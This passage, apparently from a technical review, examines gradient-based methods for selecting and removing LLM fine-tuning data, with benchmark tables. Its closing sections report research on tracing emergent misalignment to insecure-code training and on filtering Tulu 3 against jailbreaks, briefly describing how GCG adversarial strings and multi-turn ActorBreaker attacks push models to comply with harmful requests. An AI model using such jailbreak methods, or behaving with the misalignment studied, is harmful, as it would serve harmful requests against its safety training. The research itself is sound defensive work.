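Even small changes to the target can alter the selection. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of each target set that differed slightly in wording or layout but had the same content. They then selected the top 5 per cent of a pool for each version. The table shows the average overlap between two LESS selections, calculated as the number of texts in both divided by the number in either:

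| Target | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 69% | 49% |
| MMLU | 62% | 57% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 13% |
| TydiQA | 41% | 63% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 23% | 18% |
| Average | 48% | 40% |

An overlap of 48 per cent means that two selections share about 65 per cent of their texts, while an overlap of 13 per cent means that they share only about 23 per cent. Two random selections would share 5 per cent, so the content of the target still has some effect in every case. Some of the differences between selections are harmless, because candidates near the cut-off can have almost equal scores. But for HellaSwag, changing only the wording of the instruction changed most of the selected texts.

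Gu and colleagues reduce the problem by using gradients from a single layer, chosen because its updates are large and vary little between versions of the same example. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the model. Using one layer raised the average overlap to 56 per cent for Llama and 47 per cent for Qwen, and combining the ranking with text embeddings added about two percentage points more. Some improvement is to be expected, since the layer is chosen partly for its stability under rewording.

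Similar meaning doesn't guarantee similar gradients either. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared the cosine similarity of text embeddings with that of LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B for 500 pairs of texts from a semantic similarity benchmark. The two measures correlated poorly. They conclude that texts with similar meanings can affect a model differently. The comparison does not identify what makes two gradients similar, and it does not test the effect of answer format because the pairs are not instructions with answers.

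Sridharan and colleagues also grouped training examples from finance, fiction, code and mathematics by their gradients. Some clusters crossed these subjects, including one that combined words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "number". They interpret the clusters as groups of texts with similar roles in learning, such as procedural or formal reasoning. Shared notation would explain some of the clusters equally well. One cluster's typical terms include "frac" and "sqrt", which are commands for typesetting formulas, and another's include "def" and "import", which are Python keywords.

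### Passages that state a fact

Fact tracing is the search for the training passages that led a model to state a fact. Chang and colleagues used it to separate whether a passage states the fact from whether a training step on that passage makes the model more likely to give the answer. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which 2.5 on average stated the fact.

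| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top 10 | Rise in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | – | 0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | 0.41% |
| Text embeddings | 0.620 | 79% | 0.31% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 11% | 0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 36% | 0.65% |
| Gradient cosine with optimizer scaling, similar to LESS | 0.300 | 41% | 0.71% |
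| TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | 0.90% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the top sentence states the fact, 1/2 if the first such sentence ranks second, and so on. BM25 and text embeddings were much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but a training step on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as a step on the sentences they retrieved. It also raised the probability more than a step on sentences known to state the fact. Chang and colleagues found the same contrast when they searched all 365 million web passages in the pre-training data.

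Chang and colleagues read TrackStar's top web passages to see what else could influence an answer. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the training data, close to 40 per cent of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least part of a name in the question or answer. Some passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which suggests Dutch.

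Other matches were superficial. The model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", and one of the top passages was a web page that repeated a notice that entries were available only in English. Chang and colleagues suspect that such repetition adds up because the gradient covers the whole passage. The top result for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit was a page about a gaming podcast.

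The searches also responded to format. The questions followed fixed sentence templates, and the searches kept returning passages that resembled the template. TrackStar corrects for this by giving less weight to the parts of the gradient that are common to all the test questions. This step helped to find passages that state the fact, raising the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365, but it hardly changed the passages' measured effect on the model (the rise in the answer's probability went from 0.87 to 0.90 per cent).

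Sentences that state the fact may have mattered during training even though their measured effect is small. Chang and colleagues measured the effect on the finished model, which may have already learned all it could from those sentences. They also found that the top-scoring passages stated the fact more often for larger models and for models trained on more data.

### When a few tokens carry the evidence

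It is hard to know which passages in web data taught a model a fact. In October 2026 Yu and colleagues introduced CATT, a benchmark that uses invented facts so that the source of each one is known. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on tutorials, test files, cheat sheets and other documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns a single invented value. The test prompt, "The output of f(67) is", used a phrase that none of these documents contained.

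They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In some versions they also added distractors, one-line texts that use the exact wording of the test question and contain the correct value, but are about a different function. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that appear in the top N of the ranking.

Some methods did much worse with more documents per fact. TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Plain dot products and cosines performed poorly throughout.

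Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the few tokens in each document that state the value. If the model gives a token the probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The loss on the right, the negative log-odds, has a gradient in the same direction as the loss on the left, but without the factor 1 − p. After training, the model predicts the value with near certainty, so this factor shrinks the left-hand loss's gradient to almost zero at the token that matters.

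Suppose one token in a 200-token document states the value. It has p = 0.99, and its log-odds gradient has a dot product of 1 with the target. The other 199 tokens each have p = 0.5 and a dot product of 0.02 with a random sign. With the usual loss, the token that states the value contributes 0.01, while the others typically add up to about 0.14 in either direction. With log-odds, that token contributes 1 and the others about 0.28.

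Yu and colleagues therefore switched to log-odds and, where the method allowed it, averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows average recall for 50 facts:

| Method | Usual loss | Usual loss, distractors | Log-odds | Log-odds, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product (top ten tokens with log-odds) | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cosine | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
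| Cosine over eight checkpoints | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| EK-FAC (top ten tokens with log-odds) | 0.59 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | – | – |

Distractors worsened the results so much partly because they are only about 12 tokens long, compared with around 240 for the other documents, and averaging over tokens favours short texts. BM25 had an advantage because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents, which is rare in ordinary data. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects into two queues, the best gradient method reached only 0.55 even with both changes, while BM25 again reached 1.00.

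Recall measures whether a document states the fact, not whether it influences the model's answer. A distractor trains the model to give the correct value after the exact wording of the question, so it may well make that answer more likely. Yu and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset, retrained the model and measured the drop in factual accuracy. With both changes, the drop grew from 7 to 23 per cent for dot products and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. Most of the increase came from the log-odds, and using only the top ten tokens made little difference.

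Log-odds are better suited to explaining what a model has learned than to choosing new training data. A training step on a well-predicted token changes little, and the factor 1 − p accounts for this. Log-odds omit that factor, so the score no longer estimates the effect of an actual training step.

### Checking what drives a ranking

To test for format effects, one can write the target answers in several formats, such as a single letter, a short phrase and a worked solution, and score the pool against each version. If the pool's gradients are already stored, this requires computing only a few new target gradients. Splitting the target set in half, with the format unchanged, and comparing the texts each half selects shows how much the selection normally varies. If changing the format replaces far more texts than switching halves does, the ranking depends heavily on format.

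Averaging the scores over the formats makes the ranking depend less on any one format, but it doesn't isolate the skill. If the gradients for different formats are nearly at right angles, as Kim and colleagues found, their average points partly towards each format. Subtracting the score for a different task in the same format is a more direct way to isolate the skill. It uses the same arithmetic as the contrast between harmful and safe answers, and TrackStar's correction for question templates has a similar purpose.

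A format-matched random set shows whether the score adds anything beyond format. To build one, one can sort the pool by answer format, using rules like those of Kim and colleagues, and draw a random text of the same format and similar length for each selected text. One model is then trained on each set. If the two models do equally well, filtering for format would give the same benefit without computing any gradients.

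Comparing against a BM25 selection of the same size tests for shared words in the same way. Schoenegger and Roth found that word overlap and quirks of the prompts partly explained why gradient scores agreed with other kinds of method. A selection based on hidden states is also worth including, because *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, reports that hidden states can beat gradient similarity at choosing fine-tuning data and that the ranking of methods depends on the target task.

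A final check is to mix the 20 top-scoring texts with 20 random ones in the same format, hide the scores, and mark which texts require the target skill. The random texts are needed for comparison because a single match can easily fit two explanations, as in the Bengali example. If the top texts don't get more marks than the random ones, the score probably doesn't measure the skill. Reading the texts can also reveal bad content that a score doesn't detect. For a BBH question about whether a sentence was plausible, the text that LESS ranked highest contained the claim that peanuts are vegetables because they belong to the legume family.

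## Using the ranking to select or remove training data

Selecting data usually means training on the top-ranked candidates. Xia and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent of their pool, about 13,500 texts. They compared the resulting models with models trained on a random 5 per cent or on all 270,000 texts, and with the original models without fine-tuning.

| Model | Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
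|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| | TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| | TydiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| | TydiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

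LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat training on the whole pool in five, including all three for Mistral-7B. Xia and colleagues suspect that the pool contains texts that are useless or harmful for a particular task.

On MMLU, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B did best with no fine-tuning, which a comparison with random selection alone would not show. Training directly on the target examples is also a useful baseline because it takes only minutes. For Llama-2-7B, 100 steps on the nine TydiQA examples gave a score of 52.8, the same as training on 13,500 random texts but well below LESS.

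### How many examples to keep

The ranking doesn't determine how much data to select. Xia and colleagues plotted the scores in descending order and found a small group of high scores, then a sharp drop and a long, smooth decline. The best cut-off depends on how much relevant data the pool contains. On GSM8K, training on data selected by LESS gave a score of 21.0, compared with 17.0 for random data and 30.5 for the whole pool. The pool contains many worked solutions similar to GSM8K problems, and selecting only 5 per cent of the pool discards most of them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers, LESS reached 48.0, compared with 41.0 for random data and 44.0 for the whole pool.

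In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on selections of 500 to 10,000 examples. Selecting with LESS gradients gave the best results on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), while selecting with hidden states did best on GSM8K. The advantage over random selection generally shrank as the selections grew. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because selecting the whole pool gives the same data whatever the method.

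Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the best selection can gain over a random one. The limit's leading term falls as B^(−1/d), where B is the number of selected examples and d is the number of entries in each vector. With the 8,192 entries that LESS uses, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers this term by only 0.04 per cent, so it can't explain the shrinkage unless the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues think they might.

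In practice, one has to try several subset sizes, compare each subset with a random one of the same size, and choose a size by testing on questions that were not used in the scoring.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Comparing selections of equal size ignores the cost of scoring. For the LESS experiments, the total can be counted in passes through the pool, where one pass is the compute needed to train on every text once. A hidden-state method needs only a forward pass, which takes about a third as much. The table gives the cost of preparing and training Llama-2-7B for one target, with its average over the three benchmarks:

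| Training data | Passes through the pool | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 0.2 | 46.0 |
| Top 5% by hidden states | 0.5 | 42.8 |
| Top 5% by LESS | 4.4 | 49.3 |
| Whole pool | 4.0 | 49.6 |

Anyone with enough compute to run LESS for a single target therefore has enough to train on the whole pool, which worked slightly better here and produced one model for all three benchmarks instead of three. The case for LESS is stronger with Mistral-7B, where it averaged 59.4 and training on the whole pool averaged 57.0. The compute used for scoring also matters less if one datastore serves many targets or several models.

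Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared LESS with RDS+, a method based on hidden states, on seven tasks. For each task, they selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on them. Balanced random selection draws equally from each source in the pool.

| Benchmark | Random | Balanced random | LESS | RDS+ |
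|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 17.2 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex (writing code) | 27.0 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD | 83.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 18.4 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

LESS beat plain random selection by 3.3 points on average, but most of that gain came from AlpacaEval. Without that benchmark, LESS averages 45.3 and random selection 44.6. On code, LESS scored 7.4 points lower than random selection. The LESS and RDS+ figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

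RDS+ does well even though a hidden-state method did poorly in the LESS experiments. Xia and colleagues used only the last token's hidden state, whereas RDS+ averages over all the tokens, weighted by position. The two studies also used different pools and selection rules, so the failure of one hidden-state method is weak evidence against the others.

With a pool of 5.8 million examples, the RDS+ average rose to 50.5. Ivison and colleagues lacked the compute to run LESS on this pool, which would have required three gradients per example. When they included the compute for scoring, even RDS+ was worth using only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. LESS with three checkpoints takes about nine times as much compute to score a pool, so it would need a much larger advantage to justify the extra compute.

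Scoring can take less compute. *ClusterUCB* used a fifth of the usual compute and matched LESS on most of four benchmarks. Nayak and colleagues found that models with only 135 million weights could select useful data for larger ones.

### Random selection from very large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, a different team from the one that developed LESS, found no selection method that consistently and substantially beat random choice from large pools. They selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes, which has about a million, and from 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They also made five random selections from each pool. The table shows averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following:

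| Model and pool | No fine-tuning | Five random selections | LESS | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 52.9 | 57.0–59.3 | 55.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 52.9 | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 43.2 | 51.6–54.0 | 50.8 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 43.2 | 52.8–54.4 | 53.5 | 54.6 |

In three of the four cases, LESS did worse than the worst random selection. With Qwen2-7B and WildChat, the GSM8K score fell from 72.4 before fine-tuning to 60.5 after.

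These experiments did not use LESS for its intended purpose. The target set was 1,000 random examples from the same pool, so a high score meant that a text resembled the pool's contents. There is little reason to expect such texts to improve mathematics or coding. Xia, Yu and colleagues note that LESS depends heavily on the choice of target set. Their results are good evidence against using LESS as a general measure of data quality, but they provide little evidence about selection for a specific task.

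The LESS selections probably did poorly partly because they lacked variety. When the OpenHermes texts were grouped into clusters and those with the highest LESS scores were taken from each, results rose by 0.9 points for Qwen2-7B and 0.5 for Llama-3-8B, but remained below all five random selections. Selecting by text length within clusters worked better, scoring 58.2 for Qwen2-7B and 56.2 for Llama-3-8B, so length is another simple baseline to include.

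### Covering several skills

A selection method can do well on average but still reduce performance on individual skills. Dai and colleagues compared LESS with random selection at 5, 10 and 15 per cent of their reasoning data. LESS scored at least 1.5 points higher on IFEval at every size but 2 to 3 points lower on BBH.

Standardising the scores for each target corrects the differences in scale. Dai and colleagues add a second step in their method, BIDS, which selects one example at a time and favours targets that the selection so far has neglected. If Aᵢⱼ is the standardised score of candidate i for target j, the method picks the candidate with the largest value of

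gain(i) = maxⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − average score for target j among the examples already selected)

Suppose the selected examples average 1.5 for a mathematics target and 0.2 for a coding target. Candidate A scores 2.0 for mathematics and 0.1 for coding, and candidate B scores 0.4 and 1.0. A has the highest single score, but its largest gain over the average is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, for mathematics. B's largest gain is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, for coding, so BIDS picks B.

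For Llama-3-8B, BIDS averaged 44.6, 46.0 and 46.1 at the three sizes, against 43.4, 44.9 and 45.7 for random selection. Training for four epochs on the 15 per cent selection gave 47.1, slightly above the 46.7 from four epochs on all the data. Training on the full dataset gave much better results in mathematics but worse ones on BBH and IFEval, so the better choice depends on which skills matter.

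As BIDS improved the results, the highest average influence scores in the selection went down. If the effects of separate examples were additive, lower scores should have meant worse results, so Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects aren't additive.

A simpler way to cover all the targets is to cycle through the target examples, each time selecting the highest-scoring remaining candidate for that target. Nayak and colleagues found that this round-robin rule usually worked best for small selections. The rule in LESS, which ranks each candidate by its highest score for any target, did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks, perhaps because its selections covered only some of the targets. For larger selections, methods that spread selections more evenly across the targets did better. With a different candidate pool, no rule was consistently best.

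A selection that covers every target can still contain near-duplicates, which matter most when the selection is small. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines influence scores with a penalty for overlap between selected examples. With 1,350 of 270,000 examples, the method matched or exceeded full-data training on Mistral-7B. But it also generates new examples to fill gaps, so the result doesn't show the effect of selection alone.

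### Lower loss without higher accuracy

Even a selection that lowers the target loss can fail to improve the benchmark result. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, whereas the loss depends on the exact probability of the correct one. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each:

| | Probability of correct answer, question 1 | Question 2 | Average loss | Accuracy |
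|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 50% |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0% |

The loss has halved because the model is less confident in its wrong answer to question 2. But it now gets question 1 wrong as well.

The loss can also be a poor measure of how well a model gives long answers. It measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference answer, given the correct tokens before it. When the model generates an answer itself, it continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong. It may also give a correct answer in different words, which the loss does not take into account.

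Xia and colleagues saw a mismatch between loss and accuracy during training, and Nayak and colleagues found another when they compared selection methods. They sorted candidates into ten groups by similarity to the target and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. For LESS, the most similar group gave the lowest loss on all five tasks, as expected from the method's derivation. The most similar group chosen by text embeddings gave a much higher loss, but better benchmark results than the LESS group on four of the five tasks. A selection experiment should therefore report both loss and accuracy. If the loss falls but accuracy does not rise, a more precise influence score is unlikely to help, and the target set or the loss may need to change.

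### From wrong labels to harmful training examples

Removal uses the same ranking but discards the highest-scoring examples instead of keeping them. In an early example, Pruthi and colleagues searched for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images by ranking images by their influence on their own loss. A mislabelled image tends to rank high because few other images support its label. The top 20 per cent of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. With 5,000 wrong labels among 50,000 images, someone checking the top 10,000 would find over 4,000 of them, compared with about 1,000 in a random 10,000.

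A person can confirm that an image is mislabeled by looking at it, but texts that weaken a model's safety training are harder to check because they can look entirely harmless, as He and colleagues found in 2024.

Reddy and colleagues studied models whose harmful behaviour had a known cause, which was training on insecure code. Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training like this is called emergent misalignment. The researchers scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones against the models' harmful answers.

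They measured the separation with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. For example, if two insecure examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two secure ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A score unrelated to the labels would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model computing the gradients | Its own harmful answers | The other model's harmful answers | Own answers, before insecure-code training |
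|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (32 billion weights) | 0.604 | 0.247 | 0.552 |
| Mistral (24 billion weights) | 0.865 | 0.832 | 0.431 |

If the scores for secure and insecure code are normally distributed with the same spread, removing the higher-scoring half of the examples would catch about 57 per cent of the insecure ones for Qwen and 78 per cent for Mistral. With Mistral's answers as targets, Qwen's gradients ranked the secure code higher three-quarters of the time, so a filter would mostly remove secure examples.

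The last column shows that the gradients barely separated the insecure code from the secure code before the models had trained on the insecure code. In this case, they helped explain the damage afterwards but could not have been used to prevent it by screening the data in advance. Part of the later separation may also arise because the fine-tuned models had already trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Repeating the test with a model trained on the secure code would help test this.

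### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues used gradient similarity to filter Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20 per cent most similar to a set of unsafe responses and called the remainder SafeTulu. They computed all the gradients with a small Qwen model and the SimpleLoRIF shortcut, and trained four other models on SafeTulu.

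The safety tests used two kinds of jailbreak, which are attacks that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when the string is added to a request. ActorBreaker starts with innocent questions and steers the conversation towards the harmful request over several turns. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack produces an unsafe answer.

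Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three other ways of removing 20 per cent: at random, by the safety ratings of a language model, and by the gradient contrast of He and colleagues. The table gives GCG success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Full data | Random removal | Language-model ratings | Gradient contrast | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
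| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The headline reduction of up to 22 per cent is the fall from 47.7 to 37.0 for Qwen, or 10.7 percentage points. About a third or more of the attacks still succeeded against the three small models. SafeTulu's lead over the best alternative is clear for Qwen but less certain for Olmo and the larger Llama, where it is less than twice its standard error. ActorBreaker's success rate also fell for all four models, by 3 to 7 points compared with training on the full data. The filter therefore worked against two very different attacks, and gradients from one small model were useful for other model families, unlike in the insecure-code test. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general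 loss of safety leaves a less model-specific trace than emergent misalignment.

The increased resistance to attacks doesn't seem to come from the models simply refusing more requests, because refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same or fell slightly for three models and rose by 1.6 points for Olmo, within the margin of error. Scores on knowledge, mathematics, code, medicine and instruction following mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. Little of Qwen's apparent 8.9-point gain on IFEval can be attributed to the filter, because removing data at random gave almost the same gain and the full-data runs varied widely.

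The amount removed made a large difference. Reddy and colleagues repeated the GCG test on Llama 3.2 1B with different fractions:

| Share removed | Language-model ratings | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Removing 40 per cent of the data by gradient similarity lost the entire benefit. The main comparison removed 20 per cent, which put the language-model ratings at a disadvantage because they worked best at 10 per cent. When both filters removed 10 per cent, their results differed by only 1.3 points, less than the uncertainty. Gradient similarity's best result was still better than that of the ratings, at 30.3 against 35.0 (lower is better).

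One likely reason for the reversal is that the filter also removes data that teaches safety. At 20 per cent, it had already discarded about 40 per cent of two safety-training sources, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. One removed example was a plain refusal of a request for illegal pornography. Such a refusal may resemble the unsafe targets because it shares their subject, even though it teaches the opposite behaviour. Subtracting similarity to safe responses should help, but the gradient contrast, which does this, gave worse results here, perhaps because it differs from SimpleLoRIF in other ways.

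### What a successful removal leaves open

The lower attack rates show that removing this group of examples helped, but not that every example was harmful or that the ranking within the group was correct. If a tenth of the removed texts caused all the harm, the retrained models could have the same attack rates.

Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in what the filter removed. In a set of mathematics solutions that run Python code, error messages from failed code were 1.7 times as common among the removed texts as among those kept. In another set, the filter tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function. It was also more likely to remove arithmetic story problems than problems set up with algebra. They suggest that very direct answers might teach a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that these are only correlations. One could test the idea by removing only the texts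 with error messages and retraining.

The filter also changed the balance between sources. It removed 8 per cent of one mathematics collection, 19 per cent of another and more than half of a small group of hand-written answers. Some of the safety gain could come from this new mixture rather than from which texts the filter removed within each source. The random baseline doesn't rule this out, because it removed about the same share of every source. A better control would remove random texts from each source at the same rate as the filter. If that produced the same safety gain, scoring individual texts would add nothing beyond setting how much to remove from each source.

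Another useful test is to put the removed texts back in stages, starting with the highest-scoring quarter, and compare this with putting back a random quarter. If the ranking is informative within the group, the highest-scoring texts should do more damage. Likewise, for selection, removing the top quarter of the chosen texts should lower accuracy more than removing a random quarter.

Reddy and colleagues used only one set of unsafe responses as targets and tested only general safety, so their results may not extend to a specific behaviour such as flattering the user. Someone filtering data for such a behaviour would need new targets, a new test of how much to remove, and a check that the model has not lost other skills.
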